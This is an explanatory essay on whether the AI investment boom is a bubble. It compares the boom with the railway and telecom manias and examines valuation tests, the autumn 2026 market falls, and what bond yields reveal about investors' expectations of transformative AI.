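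Railway share prices peaked in 1845 and had fallen by 66% by April 1850. Dividends kept rising until 1847, when they reached 7% of the capital invested. They then fell to 2.7% by the end of 1850 and did not come near their peak again in the next twenty years. Someone who judged the railways by their dividends would therefore have been most confident about two years after share prices peaked. NVIDIA's record profits may be similarly poor evidence about the future.

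Odlyzko thinks profits collapsed mainly because the railway companies built too much, since profits also fell sharply at honest and well-run lines. Many people at the time blamed fraud, and George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, had stolen from his shareholders.

Campbell and Turner explain why competent managers joined in by comparing the railways' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly, though all would be better off if none did. In 1843, passengers had no alternative route for 67% of the sections of line between stations. By 1850, this was true of only 18% of the same sections. A company that refused to build would have lost traffic to rivals that did, and in 1850 the companies with larger networks earned higher returns. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, reasoned similarly in 2024. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* reports that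 he told investors the risk of underinvesting in AI was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting.

The railway track stayed useful for generations. Odlyzko says it is easy to argue that the British economy as a whole gained, even though most investors in ordinary railway shares lost money. The network had wasteful duplicate routes, but he doubts that a central plan from the 1840s would have been better, because so few people then understood what the country needed.

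*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes an earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, as a wildly speculative mania that was profitable for investors. Its promoters offered sail-powered trains and rocket-powered locomotives, according to *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025). Absurd claims are therefore a poor guide to how a boom will end. The success of the 1830s also shaped how investors thought about railways in the 1840s, when they should have been more suspicious.

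### The internet and telecoms, 1995–2002

The internet kept spreading during the crash in internet shares. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) reports that the number of web servers grew from about 23,000 in mid-1995 to 30 million in mid-2001 and 65 million in mid-2005. The NASDAQ index, which contains many technology companies, quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002.

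Telecom shares fell even further. The Dallas Fed calculated that American makers of communications equipment lost 86% of their value, or $793 billion, between March 2000 and September 2001. According to *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), new technology and new regulation had set off the boom and made forecasts of the industry's future very uncertain.

The most damaging forecast was that internet traffic would double every 100 days. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) reports Odlyzko's finding that it doubled every year for most of the boom. Over three years, the forecast rate would multiply traffic nearly 2,000-fold, compared with eightfold at the actual rate. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, long-distance fibre mileage grew about fivefold, and engineering advances increased the amount of data each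 fibre could carry about a hundredfold. The network's potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold. Better chips and more efficient models could similarly create a glut of AI computing, even if the number of data centres turned out to be about right.

In June 2001 only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Some owners sold their networks for a small fraction of what they cost to build. Caslon's history of the boom gives the example of a transatlantic cable that cost $850 million to build and sold for $18 million.

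Accounts differ about what happened to the fibre afterwards. IEEE ComSoc reports that much of it lay unused for over a decade, until video streaming absorbed a lot of the surplus. A contributor to the NANOG mailing list for network engineers had the impression that much of it was never used, because better fibre soon went on sale. Some companies then pushed the new fibre through spare pipes they had buried during the boom. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* disputes that companies built too many long-distance routes. The excess disappears once the analysis leaves out routes that companies had swapped with or leased from each other.

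Good companies also disappointed their shareholders. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% and took about ten years to recover. Cisco, a very profitable seller of networking equipment, did not regain its March 2000 share price until December 2025, though its yearly sales had roughly tripled by then.

### Can a boom and crash be rational?

Pástor and Veronesi showed that share prices could soar and collapse even if no investor made a mistake. Their model has an old economy, which produces nearly everything, and a tiny new one, which tries out a new technology. Nobody knows how much the technology would raise productivity, so investors learn by watching the new companies. If the estimated gain becomes large enough, the whole economy adopts the technology.

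At first, uncertainty raises the new companies' share prices, because fast growth adds more to a share's value than slow growth takes away. With an 8% discount rate and 4% annual growth, the growth formula gives a price of 25 times next year's payout. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the share is worth either about 17 or 50 times the payout. The average is 33, a third higher than before, although expected growth is still 4%. Investors don't demand an extra return for this risk while the technology is small, because its failure would hardly affect their total wealth.

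Good news about a new technology raises share prices, but it also makes the whole economy more likely to depend on that technology. Once it does, a disappointment would make everyone poorer at the same time, and investors could not avoid the risk by spreading their money across different investments. They therefore require a higher return, which lowers share prices. This effect is small at first but outweighs the good news as widespread adoption gets closer.

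Suppose that in one economy the estimated gain is just large enough for adoption, and in another it is just too small. The new companies have almost identical prospects in both, but their shares in the first are worth only

e^(−γA²σ²)

times as much as in the second. Here γ measures how much investors dislike risk, A grows with the time left for the gains to build up, and σ is the remaining uncertainty about the yearly productivity gain. Pástor and Veronesi's main example has γ = 4 and an A of about 18.2. If σ is 2 percentage points, the result is 0.59, so adoption by itself makes the shares worth 41% less.

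Investors in Pástor and Veronesi's model can't predict the crash. The economy adopted the technology in only about 2% of the simulations, and average returns across all 50,000 were fair. The boom and crash appear only when the technologies that succeeded are picked out in hindsight, which is also how Sorescu and colleagues chose their 51 innovations.

The internet boom fits the model quite well. Between 1997 and 2002, NASDAQ shares became twice as sensitive to movements in the rest of the market, as they should if the risk was spreading to the whole economy. But Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, tested the same mechanism on British railways and found little evidence for it. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that railway investors in the 1840s had trustworthy figures showing that demand would be too low. If he is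 right, they made a mistake rather than a reasonable bet that failed. The warning signs that Greenwood and colleagues found also count against the model, because it implies that nobody can predict unusually low returns.

In *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022) studied more than a million patents. They found that during bubbles, an innovation raised its creator's share price by 40% more than later results justified. The share prices of competitors hardly moved, although their profits suffered. AI investors could make the same mistake if they price several labs as winners when each lab's success would come partly at the others' expense.

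### Do bubbles leave something useful behind?

In her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, the economist Carlota Perez argued that investment manias are a normal part of how a major technology spreads. She counts five technological revolutions since 1771 and divides each into two periods of roughly twenty to thirty years. In the first, installation, the technology appears (a phase she calls irruption) and then investors rush to fund it (frenzy), including infrastructure that cautious investors would not have funded. A crash usually follows, and governments and companies adjust their rules and habits. In the second period, deployment, the technology spreads through the whole economy (synergy) until it runs short of new uses (maturity).

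Five revolutions are a small sample, and events are fairly easy to fit to the phases afterwards. Perez also regards AI as part of the computing revolution that began in 1971, so even someone who accepts her scheme can't assume that a golden age would follow an AI crash.

Jeff Bezos has said that an AI bust could be good, because "society benefits from those inventions" once the winners emerge. But a bubble isn't worthwhile just because it leaves useful things behind, since people could have waited and built them when they were needed. At a discount rate of 8%, a $100 cable that lies unused for ten years must provide benefits worth $216 at that point to justify its cost. Harford is sceptical of "good" bubbles, and reports Odlyzko's view that the railway boom of the 1860s was a disaster for investors and may have cost them more than the public gained.

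AI data centres look worse than railways on this test because most of the money goes on chips. Suppose a crash left Van Nieuwerburgh's typical $8.2 billion campus empty for six years. The $5.6 billion of chips would be worth very little by then. If the building lasts 20 years and the power equipment 25, they would still be worth about $1.9 billion, or 23% of what the campus cost. In practice, new owners would probably keep the chips running, and customers would get a few years of cheap computing but not a lasting network.

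Fibre may be a closer comparison than railways, especially if the NANOG contributor is right that the spare pipes proved more useful than some of the fibre. The AI equivalent of those pipes would be a building with a grid connection, which can take years to obtain. A new owner could install better chips if the building had enough power and cooling for them.

After a crash, the knowledge gained during the AI boom would last longest. A trained model is a file that a new owner could keep running, and the methods labs have discovered and the mathematics AI has proved would remain. Some of this would have come without the boom, but more slowly, and for that part the boom's only benefit is the time saved.

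### How AI differs from railways and telecoms

The four big technology companies building for AI are much richer than the fibre companies were, and could survive a mistake that would have bankrupted most telecom start-ups. This advantage has shrunk as they have borrowed more, and OpenAI and the smaller cloud companies don't have it. Cisco's history also shows that wealth protects a company better than it protects its shareholders.

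AI revenue has also grown much faster than railway revenue did. Anthropic's sales rose about fourteenfold in a year, and computing was scarce in 2026, while most fibre was idle by 2001. This strong demand is the best reason to think that AI will turn out differently, but the railways were also busy before their crash. Between 1842 and 1846, receipts at the ten largest companies rose by 42% while their track grew by 25%. The glut came later, when companies opened the lines that promoters had planned in 1845.

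AI spending is unusually concentrated. A few companies pay for most AI data centres, and two labs account for most of the large contracts to use them, whereas more than a thousand railway schemes competed for money in 1845. A few big builders can cut their plans quickly if demand weakens, but the failure of either lab would do far more damage than the failure of one railway.

The short life of chips makes a glut less useful to the public, but it should also shorten the glut. An unprofitable railway line could keep taking traffic from its rivals for decades. If companies have been buying the same number of chips every year and each chip lasts five years, they lose about a fifth of their original computing capacity each year after they stop buying. If capacity were 40% above demand, the surplus would be gone in less than two years, even if demand did not grow. Chip makers would suffer most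 during that time, because their sales would fall to almost nothing.

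## Do market tests and the price falls of 2026 show a bubble?

A glut of computing would show that companies had built too much, but it would come too late to help anyone valuing shares today. Analysts therefore also look for signs of a bubble in share prices and in what people write about them. Since October 2026, they have had a steep fall in those prices to interpret.

### Prices compared with profits

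The leading AI companies never looked as expensive as the leaders of 2000 by price-to-earnings ratio, which is the price of a share divided by a year's profit per share. Bomey (2026) reports in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that between 6 October and 20 November the Nasdaq lost 17.9% and NVIDIA lost 47.5%, or more than $2.5 trillion.

| Price as a multiple of earnings | Around the peak in 2000 | 2026 |
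|---|---|---|
| Large US technology companies, next year's expected earnings | About 50 | 25 in August, or 20–21 after a fall like the Nasdaq's |
| The leading equipment seller, latest earnings | Cisco, well over 100 | NVIDIA, a little over 20 on 6 October and 11–12 on 20 November |
| S&P 500, average earnings over ten years | 44 | Near 40 in late 2025 |

NVIDIA's multiples use its latest quarterly profit times four. On its past year's profit they would be higher, because profits were rising so quickly.

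The last row makes the present look much worse than the other two do. It uses a ratio popularised by the economist Robert Shiller, which divides share prices by average profits over ten years, adjusted for inflation, so that one unusually good year doesn't make shares look cheap. Which rows are the better guide depends on whether today's profits will last.

Suppose a chip maker earns $100 a share next year and pays all of it out. If those profits grow by 4% a year forever and investors use a discount rate of 8%, the share is worth $2,500, or 25 times earnings. Now suppose profits stay at $100 for three years, drop to $30 when customers finish building, then grow by 4% a year. The first three payouts are worth $258 today and everything after them is worth $595, so the share is worth about $853, or 8.5 times earnings. Someone who paid 11 times earnings because it seemed cheap would have paid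 29% too much.

This happened to the big American housebuilders, which traded at well under ten times their earnings in 2006, shortly before those earnings turned into losses. NVIDIA's customers also buy far more than they need to replace old equipment. The five largest data-centre builders are spending more than eight times as much in 2026 as in 2020, so if they only replaced what they bought six years ago, their spending would drop by almost 90%. Nobody expects such a drop, but the calculation shows how much of NVIDIA's profit comes from growth in its customers' spending rather than from how much computing equipment is used.

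Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, extended this worry to American companies in general in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. His argument relies on the Kalecki–Levy equation, an accounting identity for the whole economy:

profits = net investment + dividends + government deficit − household saving − trade deficit

Investment raises profits at first because sellers book the revenue at once while buyers spread the cost over time. The US government's deficit exceeds 6% of GDP, and Sharma attributes more than half of company profits to it. The equation can't support that claim. Because it is true by definition, it doesn't show how far profits would fall if the deficit shrank, and households might save less at the same time. Part of the AI spending also goes abroad through the trade deficit, because most of the chips come from Asia. Still, Sharma is right that profits that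 depend on a spending boom are a poor basis for judging prices during that boom.

Grantham (2026), in *Valuing AI*, uses a test that ignores profits. His investment firm, GMO, calls an asset a bubble when its price is two standard deviations above its long-term trend after inflation. If prices scattered around the trend in a bell curve, they would be that high only about 2% of the time. In January 2026 Grantham wrote that American shares had met this definition for a prolonged period. But GMO studied more than 300 episodes that met it and found a few where the old trend had ended, including oil after 1970 and India. People who expect AI to transform the economy are predicting another such exception, and the definition gives no way to identify exceptions in advance.

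### Tests for explosive prices

Statisticians have tried to avoid estimating fundamental value by looking at how a price moves. The best-known tests are SADF and GSADF, short for the supremum augmented Dickey–Fuller test and its generalised version. They compare the price with a random walk, in which the next change doesn't depend on how high the price already is. The analyst estimates

Δy(t) = α + β × y(t−1) + ψ₁ × Δy(t−1) + … + ψₖ × Δy(t−k) + ε(t)

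Here y is usually the logarithm of a price, or of a price divided by dividends or earnings, and Δy is its change from the previous month. The ψ terms allow for recent momentum, and ε is the unexplained remainder. In a random walk, β is zero. If β is negative, a high price tends to fall back. If β is positive, the price rises faster the higher it gets, which is called "explosive". For example, if a share's price is 10% above its usual relation to dividends, measured in logarithms, and that gap grows by 5% a month, the gap reaches 32% after two years and 104% after four.

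A single estimate over many years can miss a bubble because the collapse cancels out the rise. SADF avoids this by testing a short early stretch of data, retesting as each month is added, and keeping the largest result. GSADF also varies the starting date, which helps if there were several bubbles. To watch a market as it moves, analysts use the version set out in *Bubbles Talk* (Chen, Bredin and Potì, 2023). It fixes the end of the data at the latest month, tries every permitted starting date, and signals a bubble if the largest result exceeds a critical value. Analysts usually choose that value so that a true random walk would exceed it 5% of the time. Testing 100 unrelated shares, none of them in a bubble, should therefore produce about five false alarms.

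The NASDAQ of the 1990s shows the method's power and its limits. Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu, who developed SADF, dated the start of explosive behaviour to the middle of 1995, about a year and a half before Alan Greenspan, the head of the US Federal Reserve, spoke of "irrational exuberance". But the index stood at about 1,000 in mid-1995 and passed 5,000 in March 2000. Its lowest close after the crash was 1,114, so an investor who sold in mid-1995 and bought back at the bottom would have gained nothing by selling.

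Prices can rise explosively because profits do, so analysts can test the price-to-earnings multiple instead of the price. That test might well have found no sign of a bubble in NVIDIA, whose multiple was low by the standards of 2000 even at its peak. But a test based on current profits has the same weakness as the housebuilders' ratios.

Wang and Chen recommend SADF and GSADF tests for individual AI shares, groups of shares and valuation ratios. They also propose the log-periodic power law (LPPL), which fits a curve on which a price accelerates towards a critical date, with oscillations that get closer together. A newer variant adds scores for media hype. The basic curve has seven adjustable numbers, so it can fit many price histories that never end in a crash, and Wang and Chen warn about false positives. They did not run any of these tests, so their conclusion that AI has "localized bubble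 dynamics" is not a statistical finding.

*Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles* (2025) compared the dot-com years with the AI years from 2017 to 2024, using data on who cited whom in scientific papers, share indices and new listings. The citation networks of the two periods were too different to be useful for forecasting. The market data were consistent with either a new kind of bubble in AI or no bubble at all. The data also stop before the steepest part of the spending boom.

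### The 97% estimate

Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, put the probability of an AI bubble at 97%, the number that got the most attention in the autumn. Their study, from London Business School and Cambridge, uses old magazines to measure how financial journalists write during a bubble.

*Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a study in which researchers used a language model to analyze about 796,000 articles from *The Economist*. The model identified about 468,000 that discussed financial markets in substance and scored each for signs of speculation. The researchers combined the scores into an index and fed it into three statistical models. *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (Techkoll, 2026) adds that the articles date from 1843 to 2013 and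 that the researchers examined 22 bubbles in ten countries, including the railway mania of the 1840s.

Only one of the three models put the probability of an AI bubble at 97% for September 2026. The other two put it at about 40%, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026). *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026), a report by a Russian state news agency, identifies the model that gave 97% as a dynamic factor model, which looks for one hidden trend behind many series that move together. It says the same model gave 92% at the peak of the dot-com bubble.

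Wilkins gives 94% for the dot-com period, which is probably a different statistic from the 74%. Techkoll explains that the index was higher during a bubble than in a normal month in 74% of comparisons, and in 94% for the dot-com bubble. This doesn't mean that the index detects 74% of bubbles. An uninformative index would score 50%, so 74% is a real but modest success.

It is easy to see how models that use the same articles could disagree so much. Suppose bubbles take up 15% of all months, and journalists sound as worried as they did in September in 60% of bubble months. If they sound that worried in 1% of normal months, the chance of a bubble is

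(0.15 × 0.60) / (0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.01) = 91%

If they sound that worried in 10% of normal months, the chance is only 51%. With 22 bubbles to learn from, it's hard to be sure which false-alarm rate is right, especially for very strong warnings, which are rare. Any estimate of this kind is just as sensitive to the false-alarm rate, though the inputs used here are not the study's own.

Journalists raise a lot of false alarms. On average their articles implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, according to 中财网's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), while the actual rate was 5.7%. Grotteria, quoted by Wilkins, answers that the press "cries wolf all the time" and that what matters is whether the warnings are louder than usual. That is reasonable, and some evidence supports it, since 中财网 also reports that the index cut the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next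 year by 11%. But a forecast that used to be off by 20 percentage points would still be off by about 18.

The 2026 reading has other problems. The archive ends in 2013, and 俄罗斯卫星通讯社 describes the later values as an extrapolation, so the result depends on how the researchers extended the index. A modern language model was also trained on text about how the booms of 1929 and 1999 ended, so it may find more signs of speculation in articles from those years than a reader at the time would have. Warnings of a bubble are also not independent of each other. 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026) counts 58 public warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international bodies and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the previous decade. If many of the 58 repeat the same few arguments, they add much less evidence than 58 separate studies would.

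The 97% is also an estimate of the probability that a bubble existed, although the title's reference to a "major market collapse" suggests otherwise. The Intellectualist notes that none of the study's figures measures the chance of an imminent crash. A fairer summary of the study is that the probability of a bubble was between 40% and 97%. Even 40% is high, since markets are usually not in a bubble.

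中财网 reports that Owen Lamont, a finance scholar who had not thought there was an AI bubble, raised his estimate of the probability of one to 70%. His main objection in 2025 had been that companies were not rushing to sell new shares, as they tend to do when they think their shares are overpriced. Anthropic then raised more money in its listing than any company had before.

### The falls of autumn 2026

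Investors began to sell AI shares in August, according to Deutscher's *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (2026). In September, CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* reported that some Wall Street analysts thought the long rise was ending. NVIDIA's shares nevertheless reached their highest price ever on 6 October. Bomey's and Deutscher's figures together imply a price of about $238.

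| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 October | NVIDIA reaches its record |
| 16 November | NVIDIA closes at $173.73, about 27% below the record |
| 17 November | Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA's chief executive |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading and reach $115.10 |
| 20 November | NVIDIA falls 14%, the Nasdaq 5.3% and the S&P 500 3.7%. Anthropic closes at $88.91 |
| 23 November | Huang returns and NVIDIA rises 30% |
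| 24 November | Anthropic falls below its offer price |
| 25 November | NVIDIA falls 3.8% and Oracle 5%. Anthropic gains 1% |

By 20 November the S&P 500 was 11.6% below its level of 6 October. NVIDIA made up about 8% of the index in late 2025, and at that weight its own fall would account for almost four of the 11.6 percentage points.

NVIDIA's shares fell as low as $125 while Huang was away, then rebounded to about a third below their record. The falls of 46% and 48% reported by 虎嗅网 and 中财网 seem to be measured at the low.

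Bomey reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83, while Deutscher gives the price as $80. Deutscher says Anthropic raised more than $93 billion, while 虎嗅网 says it raised $81.3 billion. The amounts likely differ because banks running an offering can usually sell up to 15% more shares than planned, and $81.3 billion plus 15% is $93.5 billion.

Someone who bought at the first day's high had lost 23% by the following evening. But Bomey's figures imply that the shares closed the first day at about $97, 17% above the offer price, which is close to the average first-day gain for American listings since 1980. In 1999 the average was around 70%, according to the economist Jay Ritter. Very large offerings tend to jump less than small ones, so this is only weak evidence that buyers in November 2026 were much calmer than buyers in 1999.

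The share price in the first week may also be a poor guide to where it will settle. In most listings, employees and early investors have to wait several months before they can sell, and short sellers have few shares to borrow until then. Wang and Chen cite work by Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson, who argued that such limits let optimists set the prices of internet companies. Ofek and Richardson found that many of these waiting periods ended around the spring of 2000, just as the prices collapsed. If Anthropic's insiders face the usual restrictions, 2027 will be a better test of the price because they will be able to sell by then.

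### What a fall can prove

On 23 November Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026) called the plunge in AI shares "a good beginning". That assumes the earlier prices were too high, which a fall alone can't establish.

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $200 or $20, with equal chances. Ignoring the wait and the risk, a fair price is $110. If it turns out to be worth $20, the price falls by 82%, though investors who paid $110 hadn't overpaid given what they knew. Now suppose investors pay $150, which is 36% too much. Half the time the share turns out to be worth $200, so they make a third on their money and everyone who called it overpriced appears to have been wrong. The outcome is much weaker evidence about whether the original price was fair than people tend to think.

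Fama's objection also applies to the falls of 2026, because small changes in expectations could have produced them. By the growth formula, if a share is priced for 6% growth at a discount rate of 8%, a rise in the discount rate to 8.44% lowers its price by 18%, as much as the Nasdaq fell. If expected growth falls to 4.2% instead, the price drops by 47%, as much as NVIDIA's did.

Investors also had several plausible reasons to sell, and these should have hurt different companies. Bomey lists tighter credit, doubts about AI spending, votes against data centres in the November elections, pressure in Congress for stricter controls on chip exports, the scandal around Huang, and a Reuters report that the US securities regulator was examining NVIDIA's accounting.

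| Possible cause | Who should lose most | What the prices show |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about the returns on AI | Chip makers, clouds and labs together | On 25 November Oracle, Amazon, Google and the memory maker Micron all fell, while the Dow Jones index rose |
| Dearer credit or higher interest rates | Borrowers, and companies with distant profits | The Nasdaq fell more than the S&P 500. Oracle fell more than richer clouds |
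| Votes against data centres | Chip makers and developers | Clouds fell too, though owners of existing centres could gain from scarcity |
| Export rules | NVIDIA and AMD | These can't easily explain Oracle or Amazon |
| Huang's resignation and the accounting inquiry | NVIDIA | NVIDIA fell far more than the market and rebounded when Huang returned |

Doubts about AI's returns and worries about credit fit the general pattern best, but they are hard to separate because both hurt companies that have borrowed to build data centres. One day's prices are also weak evidence. On 25 November Anthropic rose while its suppliers fell, which would make sense if investors expected computing to get cheaper, but a 1% move could easily mean nothing.

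Bomey reports that NVIDIA had just raised its revenue outlook because of very strong demand, so bad results can't explain the fall in its share price. When a share price falls while expected near-term profits rise, investors must have lowered their expectations of later profits, demanded a higher return, or stopped expecting to resell at a higher price. Only the last of these is a bubble bursting. Micron's shares also fell by more than 4.5% on 25 November, although its chief executive had recently said that 75% of its 2027 production was already sold.

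A large part of NVIDIA's fall to $125 clearly had more to do with who was running the company than with what data centres will earn. The shares had lost about 27% by the day before Huang resigned. They then lost another 28%, and the 30% rise on the day he returned recovered most of that second loss. The resignation did have some connection to the company's business, because it involved a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud provider under investigation for alleged breaches of export controls. The report of the accounting inquiry also came in the same week.

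The rebound is also a better argument against efficient prices than the fall. NVIDIA was worth at least $2.8 trillion on 20 November, so a rise of 30% added more than $800 billion in a day. Investors may have learned something from Huang's return about the inquiries as well as the management, and the fundamental value of a company this size can change quickly. Still, it is hard to believe that his return changed that value by $800 billion. Robert Shiller argued in 1981 that share prices in general move far more than later dividends can justify, and a swing like this supports him. But it doesn't show whether NVIDIA was underpriced on the Friday or overpriced on the Monday.

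## Do investors believe that AI will transform the economy?

NVIDIA's share price reflects its management, its accounts and export rules as well as AI, so it is a poor guide to how investors expect AI to affect the whole economy. Government bonds avoid most of these complications. An inflation-linked bond pays a known amount of purchasing power on a known date, and its price depends mainly on how much people expect to need the money then. Someone who expected AI to make everyone very rich within twenty years, or to kill everyone, would see little point in saving for the years after that.

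### Interest rates as a test

Economists put this reasoning into a formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + γg

Here ρ is impatience, g is the expected yearly growth in people's consumption, and γ measures how fast extra money loses value as people grow richer. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, expected growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. A promise of $100 in thirty years sells for about $41 at a rate of 3% and 3 cents at 31%.

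A risk of extinction also raises the real interest rate, because people save less for years they may not live to see. A 5% yearly risk would add about 5 percentage points. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses these effects to test whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that raises growth far above its historical rate, with 30% a year as a rough benchmark. If they did, long-term real rates should rise well before it arrived, whether they expected riches or extinction. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless while fast growth might make some of them more valuable.

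In January 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded from the low rates on loans of 30 to 50 years that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the market was badly wrong about it. They later compared countries and found that real rates were higher where people expected faster growth. Earlier studies, many using short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative link.

Real rates have since risen a lot. The US ten-year real rate was 2.06% in July 2025 and 2.36% a year later, against a long-term average of 0.99% (YCharts, *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*, 2026). It reached 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and 2.95% a few days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). In August the government sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at 2.973%, the highest rate in nearly 25 years (Enna, *30-year TIPS reopening gets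 real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). Fear of inflation explains little of the recent rise, since most of the increase in ten-year yields between February and September was in real rates (Chinn, *Is It Real?*, 2026).

A real rate of 2.95% is still far below 31%, and by the formula it implies expected growth of just under 2%, which is ordinary. AI may have pushed rates up even if nobody expects it to transform the economy. In March, Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that borrowing for data centres was probably already raising rates. Halperin also thought an expected rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect, because long-term rates had moved by three or four percentage points since the pandemic, probably for other reasons.

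Halperin's claim was only that markets don't expect 30% growth "with any strong degree of confidence". That qualification matters a great deal. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year for twenty years, and investors then see some chance that growth jumps to 30% for the next ten. With the same ρ and γ, the real rate on a thirty-year bond would be:

| Chance of the jump | Real rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
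| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| Certain | 11.6% |

A 10% chance of explosive economic growth adds only a third of a percentage point to interest rates. It could add no more than 0.36 points even if the jump came tomorrow, because the bond would keep its full value in the other 90% of cases. Rates near 3% are therefore strong evidence that bond investors don't expect explosive growth, but only weak evidence against their giving it a 10% chance.

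### Bond prices when new models come out

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so it may be more informative to watch how rates change when there is news about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tracked the yields on US government bonds, which are the yearly returns that buyers receive, around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. They covered the period from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it.

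Bond yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds, falls this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time in a window of 15 days either side of each date, and 13% of the time in the longer window.

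They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The typical forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13 others. Yields fell reliably only around the 17 releases that looked like good news for AI progress.

The result is less solid than these figures suggest. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so on an average day that year almost four of the 61-day windows overlapped. The method handles this by assuming that all releases in a group have the same effect and that these effects add up. Leaving out two or three particular releases can make the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. Oddly, neither the S&P 500 nor NVIDIA's shares moved reliably around the same dates.

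Chow and colleagues' argument implies that good news about AI should have caused rises instead of these falls. Taken literally, the simple formula with γ = 2 implies that each release lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points. The 30 releases together would have lowered it by 1.47 points, which is most of rich countries' normal growth. It is hard to believe that investors came to expect so much less growth because AI models kept improving.

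Alternatively, each release may have led investors to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such plenty that money stops mattering, by 0.098 percentage points. Those reductions add up to 2.93 points, so investors would have had to start with an estimate of nearly 3% a year. Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether this was the whole explanation. An extreme outcome would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change at long maturities, which suggests that something else also contributed.

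*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a Marginal Revolution blog post about an early version of the study, answered its title question "No". Andrews and Farboodi now lean towards yes, reasoning that investors must take AI seriously if a new chatbot can move the price of government debt. The two answers are compatible, because investors may think that AI will matter to the whole economy without thinking that it will make bond buyers rich.

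The g in the formula is the growth of consumption among the people who buy the bonds, which may differ from the growth of the economy. If bond buyers expect AI to shrink their own consumption by 1% a year, then with ρ = 1% and γ = 1 the real rate is zero, however fast everyone else gets richer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model along these lines by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. But in Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to be rich when AI takes over human work, and one-year rates rise to 10–16%. Since reasonable models can produce either result, the direction in which rates move is weak evidence of whether investors expect AI to transform the economy.

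Yields may have fallen for other reasons. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of insurance against an American default. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* attributes about half of the fall to a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds. PIMCO manages bond funds and benefits when people find bonds attractive, but it used a model from the Federal Reserve's staff. In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), Nicholas Decker objects to the original test because growth also brings new and better goods. People who expect that they could buy an extra twenty years of healthy life in 2050 might save more for it, which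 would lower rates.

A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), found that bond yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their makers can run, and rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. This fits the idea that bond buyers worry about their own share of the gains from AI. Open models might spread those gains more widely, so that bond buyers expect to receive some of them. This explanation is a guess, because few open models were important enough to study.

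### A small chance of an enormous payoff

Investors may have good reason to fund AI even if they think it has only a 10% chance of transforming the economy. If they invest $1 trillion for a 10% chance of $20 trillion, the expected payoff is $2 trillion, twice what they spent. They will probably lose everything, but venture capital funds routinely make such bets and do well if one in ten succeeds.

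The fund relies on its bets being independent. If it backs ten unrelated start-ups, each with a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If all ten depend on the same AI breakthrough, that chance is only 10%.

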